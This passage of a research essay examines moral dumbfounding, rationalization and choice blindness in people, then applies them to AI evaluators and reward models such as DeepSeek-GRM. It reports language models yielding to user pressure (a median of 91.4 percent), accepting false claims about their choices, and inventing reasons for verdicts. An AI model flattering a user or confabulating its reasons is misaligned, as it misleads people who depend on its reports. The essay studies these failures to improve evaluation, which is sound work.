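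The Julie and Mark experiment was reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which was never peer reviewed. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, University of Virginia undergraduates considered three stories, one about the siblings, one about cannibalism, and one about Heinz, who can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. The students could also drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and sign an agreement giving the experimenter their souls after death. An interviewer played devil's advocate against the reasons they gave.

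*"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (McHugh, 2018) reports that the students defended their verdicts on Heinz better than those on the two taboo stories, where they more often admitted that they had no reason or simply declared that the act was wrong. At the start, 20 percent thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. Björklund and colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for the reaction of those who still called it wrong, defining it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

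McHugh reports a final sample of 30 students, so the rise from 20 to 32 percent is a difference of three or four people. For a long time, this study was almost the only direct evidence for a phenomenon that influenced many theories of moral judgment.

### Did people have reasons after all?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had reasons for their verdicts but the interviewer had talked them out of stating these. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that sex would not damage their relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

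Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewer told 19 of these that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of them changed their verdict, but most gave up their reasons. The average number of reasons that disapproving students picked from a list of five fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet at the end of the interview, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

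The students had even given up reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address, such as that the siblings had risked harming each other. Taking such a risk can be wrong even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. When the experimenters asked 17 of the students about the inconsistency, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons, and most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

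In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for their verdict. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of these 14 had still condemned the siblings, so the experimenters interviewed them. One man said he had only been reporting what society thinks. One woman withdrew her verdict and another gave up her principle, the two revisions that reflective equilibrium allows. The last man admitted the inconsistency but kept both his verdict and his principle. Royzman and colleagues count him as the only dumbfounded person in the sample.

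These studies are good evidence that people had reasons, but much weaker evidence that the reasons produced their verdicts. Students may have already thought the act was wrong and therefore believed that the siblings would suffer. Royzman and colleagues allow for this, citing research by Gray and colleagues in which people quickly inferred harm from wrongdoing. This possibility does not affect their main argument, because someone who sincerely believes in the harm has a reason, wherever the belief came from. But if the verdict came first, convincing people that the siblings are fine would not make them approve of the act.

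McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, illustrate the problem with an example about two bored friends. John suggests a swim, and Pat says it is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat accepts the crowds as a reason not to go, but he had already decided against it without thinking of them.

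So McHugh and colleagues propose two further conditions for attributing a verdict to a principle. People should state the principle before anyone shows it to them, and apply it consistently in other cases. In the team's largest study, 502 people read the story online, along with arguments in the siblings' defence. They then said either that the siblings' behaviour wasn't wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted the 88 people who chose the third answer as dumbfounded.

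The researchers then excluded people whose verdicts they could attribute to one of two principles. The harm principle is that the act is wrong because it may hurt someone, and the norm principle is that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. The result depends heavily on how much evidence it takes to exclude someone.

| People excluded | People left | Dumbfounded | Share of all 502 |
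|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 | 17.5% |
| Anyone who endorsed either principle | 84 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Anyone who endorsed and stated the same principle | 294 | 52 | 10.4% |
| As above, but the harm principle counts only if the person also applied it elsewhere | 345 | 69 | 13.7% |

The second row uses Royzman and colleagues' rule and gives almost the same rate as their 1 in 53. The two teams therefore disagree more about when a principle counts as someone's reason than about how people behave.

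Endorsing a principle is clearly too weak a test of whether it drives someone's verdict. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 66 had endorsed a principle that supposedly explains why people condemn it. But the consistency test is too strict. To pass, people had to condemn boxing, contact sports and potentially harmful activities in general, and only one of the 111 participants in an earlier study did. Someone can reasonably think that boxers may risk a broken nose but that siblings should not risk their relationship. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may hold narrower principles about harm than the one they tested.

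Some people continue to condemn an act after admitting that they can't say why. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found that 20 percent of one sample and 16 percent of another did so in computer-based tasks. Counting people who only declared that the act was wrong raised the rates to 32 and 24 percent. *Just wrong?* reports the same phenomenon in China, India and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa.

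The cause of moral dumbfounding is less clear. If giving reasons takes effort, people with less attention to spare should give fewer of them. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence for this. But in seven studies in his thesis, McHugh tested two explanations of dumbfounding and found only weak support for either.

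### Principles that fit people's verdicts without their knowing it

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) write in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that a central reason for thinking moral verdicts come from intuition is that people often can't give a rational basis for strong moral convictions. But people who can't state a principle may still be following one. Most English speakers would say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", though few could give the rule. To find out whether moral verdicts are similar, an experimenter has to work out which principle fits someone's verdicts and compare it with the one they state.

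Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) did this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They tested three principles:

- **Action:** harm that someone causes by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
- **Intention:** harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm they foresee as a side effect.
- **Contact:** harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.

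Online volunteers judged pairs of cases designed to differ in only one of these respects. For example, suppose someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track that loops back towards them. In one version, the trolley stops because it hits a man on the loop, so his death is the means of saving the five. In the other, a heavy object on the loop stops the trolley, and the man, who is standing in front of the object, dies as a side effect.

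People's verdicts fitted all three principles. The researchers then asked those who had judged paired cases differently to explain why. About 80 percent gave an adequate explanation when the cases differed in action, about 60 percent when they differed in contact, and only about a third when they differed in intention.

Most people distinguished between means and side effects in their verdicts but could not state the distinction, so their justifications left out something that affected those verdicts. This differs from the failure Nisbett and Wilson found in the stocking survey, because the unstated influence was a principle that many moral philosophers defend. An evaluator's verdicts could likewise follow a respectable principle that never appears in its rationales, so an inadequate rationale does not show that the verdict is bad.

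The results for the action principle are stronger evidence of conscious reasoning, though they don't prove that people used the principle to reach their verdicts. Someone who has just judged two similar cases differently can look for the difference and assume that it was the reason. But people could have done the same with the intention principle, and most of them failed. With the contact principle, some people recognised that physical contact had affected their verdicts but denied that it should. Stating the principle gives them a reason to reconsider those verdicts. The role of conscious reasoning therefore differs among the three principles.

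### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers know the intention principle well. They have argued for centuries about a version of it called the doctrine of double effect. If people's verdicts went wrong mainly because they couldn't state the relevant principles, philosophers' verdicts should be unusually stable.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people read familiar moral cases, and compared several hundred philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. One pair of cases, which Singer discussed, was diverting a trolley towards one man and pushing a man in front of it. People who read about pushing first tended to judge diverting more harshly, and so were more likely to treat the two alike. Order is a cue with no bearing on whether either act is wrong, but it affected philosophers about as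 much as everyone else.

The researchers later asked whether people accepted the general principles behind the cases. Philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had read the cases. Those who had read about pushing first tended to see less difference between the two acts, and they were also less inclined to endorse the doctrine of double effect.

In reflective equilibrium, it is acceptable to change a principle to fit one's verdicts, but here the verdicts had changed because of an irrelevant cue, the order of the cases. A philosopher could have defended the resulting principle with excellent arguments, and might have defended its rival equally well after reading the cases in the other order. The experiment doesn't settle whether the philosophers changed their principles to fit their verdicts or the order affected both separately, but in either case the principles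 did not keep the verdicts stable.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that encouraging philosophers to reflect did not reduce the effect of order on their judgments. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. Their choice between two public health programmes also still depended as much on whether the description mentioned lives saved or lives lost. Both effects were just as large among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

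These experiments used cases on which philosophers disagree and many people feel torn. They don't suggest that reading order would change a philosopher's verdict on a clear case, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But developers also use evaluators for close calls, such as choosing between two decent answers, where a small irrelevant influence can decide the verdict.

### Choosing a principle to suit the outcome

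Philosophers presumably did not care which case they read first, but people who care about the outcome have a motive to choose one principle over another. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most evidence of motivated reasoning concerns people's judgments about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are, whereas moral judgments are often about strangers.

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, studied cases in which people had political sympathies but nothing personal to gain. Participants considered whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save many others. Some read that the man was called Chip Ellsworth III, which suggested he was white, and others that he was called Tyrone Payton, which suggested he was black. Liberals were more likely to endorse sacrificing one person for the greater good when the man was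 Chip. More conservative participants showed no such difference.

Conservatives were more willing to accept a military attack that unintentionally killed innocent civilians when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no significant difference. In a further study, the researchers tried to change people's sympathies by showing them words associated with either patriotism or multiculturalism. Those who saw the patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi deaths caused by American forces. Trying to change sympathies directly matters because liberals and conservatives differ in many ways, so comparing the two groups isn't enough to show that a preference caused the difference in their verdicts.

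Someone who saw only one version of a case would have no reason to suspect bias, since it is reasonable to argue either that one death is better than a hundred or that nobody may kill an innocent man. The bias appears only when the experimenter changes the name and more people switch to the other argument.

Uhlmann and colleagues also gave people both versions of the sacrifice case, one after the other. Liberals showed the same bias in the first version they read, but those who had accepted the sacrifice of Chip generally went on to accept the sacrifice of Tyrone. Their bias had led them to adopt a principle, which they then applied even when it went against that bias.

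This is the causal structure called selection, with an important addition. People remembered their principle, so it could later work against the preference that had led them to choose it. Even if they only wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, the principle they had stated limited what they could say next. But consistency does not remove the original bias, because people who first approve of sacrificing Chip may then approve of sacrificing everyone in later cases too.

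### When arguments change verdicts

If people reasoned only to defend verdicts they had already reached, the quality of an argument should make little difference to their verdicts. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, using a story about consensual sex between adult siblings much like Haidt's. Some participants read a strong defence of the siblings, which was that people feel disgust at incest because the feeling protected our ancestors from having unhealthy children, and that this is no reason to condemn siblings who use contraception. Others read a weak defence, roughly that if the siblings make love, there will be more love in the world.

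The researchers also varied how soon people could answer. When participants answered straight away, the strong argument was no more persuasive than the weak one. After two minutes to think, those who had read the strong argument were more accepting of the siblings' behaviour than those who had read the weak one. Both groups read the same story and had the same time to think, so the difference came from the argument.

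This result fits poorly with Haidt's model, though it doesn't refute it. The model allows one person's arguments to influence another, and here the experimenters supplied the arguments. But Haidt expected arguments to work mainly by triggering new feelings, which he describes as fast. A good argument probably wouldn't need two minutes to trigger a feeling. More plausibly, people needed that time to work out whether the argument was good. The experiment doesn't show that people would have thought of the argument themselves, or that they usually reason like this when nobody has given them one.

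Time to reflect did not protect the philosophers from order effects, but it did help Paxton and colleagues' participants tell a good argument from a bad one. This may be because an argument gives people something definite to evaluate. Someone who has an extra minute but doesn't know that order has influenced them may spend it finding more support for the verdict they already have.

Reasoning can also affect a verdict long before someone gives it. Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that Haidt's model leaves out verdicts that have become automatic through earlier reasoning. Suppose a woman becomes a vegetarian after reading about factory farming and thinking about it for months. Ten years later, the smell of bacon disgusts her at once. If an experimenter measured only that moment, her feeling would seem to come first and any argument would look like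 an afterthought, even though her earlier reasoning caused the disgust.

Joshua May defends moral reasoning more generally in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), arguing that moral judgment is largely inference, much of it unconscious. A person may infer from subtle features of a case that someone acted intentionally or took a needless risk, but be unable to reconstruct the inference afterwards. On this view, dumbfounded people may have reasoned well but be bad at describing their reasoning.

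May also presents a dilemma for those who want to discredit moral judgment as a whole by pointing to what influences it. They would need influences that are both morally irrelevant and powerful, and May thinks there is little evidence of these. Whether an agent intended harm has a large effect on verdicts but is morally relevant, while a bad smell in the room is irrelevant but has at most a small effect. The order effects among philosophers are among the harder cases for him, since order is plainly irrelevant and the experts did no better than anyone else. Still, order changes only some people's verdicts on some cases, and that is far from enough to discredit moral judgment as a whole.

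May's defence is less help to someone who has to rely on a written rationale. If good moral reasoning is often unconscious, people can have good reasons for their verdicts and still misreport those reasons. The participants who distinguished means from side effects without noticing may be an example. He would say that they reasoned well, but anyone who believed their explanations would have misunderstood how they judged.

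### Can invented reasons be useful?

Fiery Cushman, who worked on the studies of harm principles and philosophers, later argued that inventing reasons has some merit. In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), he describes rationalization as a two-stage process. After acting, a person makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, then adopts them as their own. Psychologists had shown many times that people do this, but had said little about why.

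Cushman's answer begins with the fact that people act from habit, instinct and social custom as well as from reasoning. Experience, evolution and culture have shaped these other influences, so they can contain a great deal of useful information, but not in a form that people can reason with. A person can turn some of this information into explicit beliefs by asking what would have made an action sensible. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction because it is false as an account of why the person acted but can improve their later decisions.

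For example, a woman might soak bitter cassava for several days before cooking it only because her mother did. When her son asks why, she tells him after some thought that the root must be poisonous otherwise. She had never believed this before, so it can't have been her reason. But it is true, because bitter cassava can release cyanide if it isn't processed properly. She can now warn a visitor not to taste the raw root, which she would not have known to do from habit alone.

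By contrast, a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's survey who decided she had chosen the right-hand stockings for their finer weave would have been wrong, because all four pairs were identical. Her choice gave her no information about quality, so if she then paid extra for the same weave elsewhere, her rationalization would have cost her money.

Whether rationalizing a moral verdict helps depends on where the verdict came from. Disapproval of Julie and Mark may reflect generations of experience of what incest does to families. If so, someone who explains it by saying that the siblings' relationship will suffer may have arrived at a true belief, even if they made it up on the spot. But the disapproval may be only a defence against inbreeding, as in the strong argument that Paxton and colleagues used, and then the same explanation could be false. The person giving the explanation can't easily tell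 which origin their disapproval has.

Cushman compares rationalization with reflective equilibrium, since both derive general beliefs from particular responses. But someone who assumes there is a good reason behind every habit will never give one up, and will find a reason even for the habit of choosing whichever item is on the right.

Several critics accepted that rationalization may be useful but doubted that its purpose is to produce true beliefs. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka suggested that it may make people more predictable. If a man says he left a party early because he values sleep, and then starts living by that value, his friends know what to expect of him, even if that wasn't why he left. An evaluator that adopts "more detail is better" to justify its preference for long answers also becomes easier to predict, though its verdicts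 may be no better. In another commentary, Jesse Graham pointed out that rationalization can do harm when whole groups share it, because a group can adopt a moral story that excuses what it has already done to others.

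## Choice blindness: defending a verdict one did not give

Nisbett and Wilson showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but they couldn't show that any one shopper had explained her choice wrongly. A later method can show this for individuals. Someone chooses between two options, and the experimenter secretly swaps the chosen option for the rejected one, then asks for the reasons behind the choice. Many people miss the swap and explain a choice they never made. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

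In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the photograph of the other woman.

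Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Adding the swaps they later claimed to have noticed brings the total to at most 26 percent. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different.

Some explanations applied only to the photograph in the participant's hand, as when someone who has picked a blonde woman says he likes her dark hair. Others applied only to the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looks solemn. Raters found explanations of swapped and unswapped choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of this result, that people may also make up their explanations of choices they really did make.

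### Reversed moral opinions

People might defend the wrong face because they don't much care which one they chose. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested for the same effect with moral opinions. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

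Some of the statements were on a slip of paper glued lightly to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out three statements, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

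Participants corrected 34 percent of the reversed principles and 49 percent of the reversed issues on the spot, usually thinking they had misread the question. In all, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9, participants missed almost a third of the reversals.

Hall and colleagues removed any mention of the rating from the transcripts and had three raters judge which side people had argued for. All three agreed that 53 percent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

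This supports Haidt's view that people construct moral reasons after the fact, but it also challenges his account, because if a strong intuition had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. Hall and colleagues suggest that argument matters more to moral judgment than intuition-based theories imply. Participants also had a decent reason to accept the reversal, since the rating was in their own handwriting. Most people would trust that over a vague sense of having thought something else.

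People who defend a swapped answer may even have changed their minds. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, by Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett, distinguishes "choice error", in which someone is wrong about what her choice is, from "choice change", in which she knows her present choice but doesn't realise that it used to be different. According to a summary on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020), many cases are choice change, which threatens our stability and coherence as agents more than our self-knowledge. On this reading, a woman who defends surveillance after the swap now favours it, and the reasons she gives may be her real reasons for her new opinion, but they are not the reasons for the rating she gave a few minutes earlier.

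### Annotators comparing AI answers

Developers pay annotators to choose the better of two AI answers, and train reward models on the choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 50 annotators hired online, who each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed only the answer the annotator had rejected and presented it as the one she had chosen.

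The annotators noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One annotator had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The annotator praised this answer as specific and accurate.

But those justifications were a minority. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which answer they described, then had the results checked by hand.

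| What the justification described | Number of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu treats the 69 justifications that described the original choice as a sign that annotators had detected the swap without being aware of it. A simpler explanation is that many of them wrote about the answer they remembered without rereading the one on the page. If so, they missed the swap, but their justifications may still have been good explanations of their original choice. Nine annotators who had not objected to any swap also described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have noticed and kept quiet. The 91 percent of swaps that passed without objection therefore greatly overstates how often annotators clearly invented reasons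 for a choice they hadn't made, which the table suggests was about a fifth of the time.

### Evaluators told that they chose the other answer

One apparent solution is to replace the annotators with AI evaluators. In a pilot, Wu had the language model DeepSeek-V3 choose between two answers and explain its choice. In the next message, Wu thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. The model objected in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it praised the answer it had rejected as direct and focused, after first calling it "unhelpful and repetitive".

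The 99 objections are poor evidence of self-knowledge. When a model replies in a conversation, its input contains everything written so far, including its own earlier verdict and explanation. Anyone who read the same transcript could have corrected the experimenter just as well. The annotators had no such record to consult, so it would be unfair to conclude that DeepSeek-V3 knows its own mind better than the annotators know theirs.

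In the main experiment, Wu gave fifteen models 200 pairs each and followed up their choices in three ways. In one condition, the experimenter calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer, as in the pilot. In another, the experimenter stated the model's choice correctly but pressed it to reconsider, saying the other answer was much better. In the control condition, the experimenter used the same wording as in the calm misattribution but named the answer the model had chosen.

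Nine models accepted the calm misattribution at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 percent. Under pressure, the median model among the thirteen with usable results gave in 91.4 percent of the time. These models had usually been able to correct a false statement about their choice, so Wu reasonably concludes that they gave in to please the user, not because they had lost track of their choice.

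Wu then repeated the calm misattribution, but had the models give their first verdict as a letter with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accepted the misattribution 51.7 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. Wu highlights this jump in the abstract, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Six still caught nearly every misattribution, and one caught more than before.

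| Who chose | What they could see when explaining | Swaps or misattributions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing faces | The rejected face | 87% |
| People rating moral statements | The reversed statement and their own rating | 59% |
| Annotators | The rejected answer | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pilot | Both answers, its verdict and its explanation | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both answers, its verdict and its explanation | 1.5% |
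| DeepSeek-R1 | Both answers and its verdict | 51.7% |

Even the letter alone was enough to show that the experimenter was wrong, so a model that passes this version of the test may still only be reading the letter. DeepSeek-R1's failures show that it often didn't use the text it was given. Newer models have replaced most of the fifteen and may well have different rates, but reading would also explain a high score from them.

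Wu also reports that models accepted more misattributions when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human annotators' choice, and a model can have a strong preference that annotators don't share.

In a final experiment, Wu flipped some of the human choices in a dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. Flipping 10 percent lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping 16 percent halved the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers, and flipping 33 percent halved the larger model's gap. Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss serious damage to their data. But choice blindness doesn't cause this damage by itself, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers and the platform records the choice before the annotator explains it. The experiment on annotators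 gives developers more reason to distrust the explanations than the choices.

### Remembering a choice without rereading it

A better test would check whether a model can tell what it intended without inferring it from the transcript. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a report as introspective only if the model's internal state influences it directly, not through text the model has already written.

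Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it processed the original sentence. This time the model more often said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern for some other word, or adding the "bread" pattern only after the forced reply, did not have this effect.

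The text was the same with and without the added pattern, so the model must have used something it had computed before the reply. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than DeepSeek-V3's 99 objections, though Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. The experiment also shows how a model can have some access to its earlier states and still give a false explanation.

Models usually do worse when nobody asks them about their intentions. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions and replaced every "the" with an odd word such as "scarf" as they wrote. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 percent of replies remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1 percent said that someone or something had substituted a word. Some replies blamed a typo or the user, and one model said it had been trying to be playful.

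After a swap, all 19 models became less certain about the next word. Cetoli takes this to mean that they registered the swap internally, but a stray "scarf" makes the next word harder to predict whoever put it there. The measurement shows that the text had become unusual to the models, but not that they could tell it wasn't theirs.

### Explanations that follow whatever was chosen

A model asked about an earlier choice sometimes never made one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that question, so each model was in the same state every time and couldn't have been holding option 3 in one run and option 7 in another.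 The difference appeared only when it answered, because models usually pick their words partly at random, according to probabilities.

Shkolnikov then let the models choose an option at random in this way and added the choice to the conversation. The models stuck to that choice about 99 percent of the time afterward, and their explanations fitted whichever option had come up. In another condition, he told the model beforehand that it had secretly chosen option 8 because 8 is an even number. When he later asked for an explanation, the model gave that reason.

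So the models didn't always invent a new reason when one already existed. But that reason was written in their instructions, and reporting it took no more self-knowledge than DeepSeek-V3 needed to reread its verdict. The experiment does not show whether a model can report a reason that was never written down.

The same thing can happen when an evaluator gives its verdict before its rationale. Suppose it is torn between two answers and has a 60 percent chance of choosing A. In 100 runs, it will choose and defend A about 60 times and B about 40 times. The evaluator is in the same state before each verdict, so no rationale can correctly identify a reason why one run produced A and another B. A rationale might still correctly identify what made A more likely than B. Asking for the rationale first doesn't remove the randomness, but a principle that came up by chance may then produce the verdict.

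### Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

A verdict in the conversation can affect what the model decides next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx".

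Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when the first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1 percent when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Seeing its own answer gave it no new information about the city, yet raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2 percent of trials when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. Choice-supportive bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it.

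Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was only copying its first answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when they left its real answer in place. So it was usually reconsidering the question, but about a quarter of the time it kept an obviously wrong answer it had never given.

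An evaluator that accepts a swapped verdict for answer B may go on to prefer B as well as defend it, much as in the choice change that Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe. Developers who ask an evaluator to check its own scores should therefore hide the scores or attribute them to another model.

### What a defence of the wrong verdict proves

Someone who defends a swapped verdict can produce reasons for either side, but their reasons for the original verdict may still have influenced it. The swap happens after the verdict, so it cannot change what produced the verdict.

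Suppose a teacher gives a prize to one of two essays because it is better organised. A week later a colleague hands her the other essay, tells her it won, and asks why. She looks through it and praises its vivid examples. She has made up this reason, but organisation still decided the prize. Her answer shows only that she trusts her colleague and doesn't remember the essays well.

A missed swap is evidence of invented reasons only if people who invent their reasons miss swaps more often than people who don't. Suppose people who invent their reasons would miss 95 percent of swaps and everyone else would miss 80 percent, since they also trust the experimenter. If someone is equally likely at first to be in either group, a missed swap raises the probability that she invents her reasons from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent.

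The radical reading of the face experiment, that people make up their explanations of real choices too, has a similar weakness. Raters could not tell explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones, but people may still have arrived at the two in different ways. Readers likewise can't rely on the confidence or detail of a rationale to tell whether it is faithful.

This limits what developers can learn by giving an evaluator the opposite of its own verdict and asking it for a rationale. If the evaluator writes new principles to suit the new verdict, it can fit principles to a verdict, but it may not have done so for its original one. The result is more informative if its principles stay the same, because then it isn't simply matching them to whatever verdict it is given.

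### Human rationales as a standard for evaluators

Developers may grade an evaluator's rationales by how closely they resemble human ones, or train the evaluator on human rationales. Either way, they need to decide what the human rationales are a standard for.

Human rationales can be a good guide to what supports a verdict, because anyone can check them against the answers. The praise for the Lucifer answer fails that check, since the answer has its facts wrong. Human rationales are a much less certain guide to what produced the verdict, even for the person who wrote them. An evaluator that imitates them well has learned to write what people write after choosing, including whatever they made up, so its rationales will be plausible but may not be faithful. An evaluator whose rationales look nothing like an annotator's may still accurately explain its own verdicts.

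Close resemblance may not require much content. More than a third of the justifications in Wu's swap trials were too vague to describe one answer more than the other. An evaluator could match these by writing "clear and informative" next to every verdict.

Wu recommends, among other things, having annotators state their criteria before they choose. That would stop them from inventing criteria to justify a choice they have made, though they could still pick criteria that favour the answer they already like. Developers could also keep both answers on the screen while annotators write, as professional platforms often do, and include a few swaps to check who is paying attention. An annotator who catches every swap knows which answer she chose, but she could still be wrong about why she chose it.

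## DeepSeek-GRM: a reward model that writes its own principles

DeepSeek-GRM states its criteria before it scores, as Wu recommends for annotators, though only after reading the answers. Liu and colleagues published the design in April 2025 under the name Self-Principled Critique Tuning. They tested it on models that are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The design has lasted, including the feature most important to this question, that training rewards only the verdict.

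### From supplied principles to generated ones

Earlier systems, such as Constitutional AI, worked from lists of principles that people had written. Liu and colleagues object that such lists are static, limited in scope and possibly biased. An evaluator that works from a supplied list follows this formula:

critique ~ r_θ(question, answers, principles)

The sign "~" means that the model samples the text, so it can come out differently each time, and θ stands for the model's parameters. DeepSeek-GRM adds a step in which the same model writes the principles:

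principles ~ p_θ(question, answers)

critique ~ r_θ(question, answers, principles)

scores = f(critique)

Here f only copies the scores out of the text. Each answer gets a whole number from 1 to 10.

Both sampling steps take the answers as input, so the answers can affect the critique directly as well as through the principles. The formulas therefore don't show whether the principles affect the critique at all.

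The model's instructions list four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance. The model is also told to add criteria specific to the question, with weights, and then to write an analysis and an overall score for each answer. The model writes this score itself, and no program calculates it from the weights.

In one of the paper's examples, the scores don't follow the weights. A user has complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. Answer 1 admits that it has no live data and explains how to look prices up. Answer 2 supplies new prices. DeepSeek-GRM wrote six criteria and identified in its analysis which answer did well on each.

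| Criterion | Weight | Did well |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate real-time prices | 30% | Answer 2 |
| Guidance on analysis | 20% | Answer 1 |
| Updated table | 15% | Answer 2 |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | Answer 1 |
| Risk warning | 10% | Both |
| Recommended sources | 10% | Both |

Answer 2 did well on criteria worth 65 percent of the total weight and answer 1 on criteria worth 55 percent, but the model scored answer 1 higher, by 7 to 5. Liu and colleagues present this as a failure because the human label favoured answer 2. They blame the model's inability to check live prices and possibly unbalanced weights. But the model had credited answer 2 with accurate prices in its analysis, and the weights also favoured answer 2. Answer 1 may have won because it was honest about its limits, which is a good reason but not one of the model's listed criteria. Or answer 1 may have done very well on its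 criteria and answer 2 only fairly well. A single example, chosen because it went wrong, can't show how often this happens.

### Training on the verdict alone

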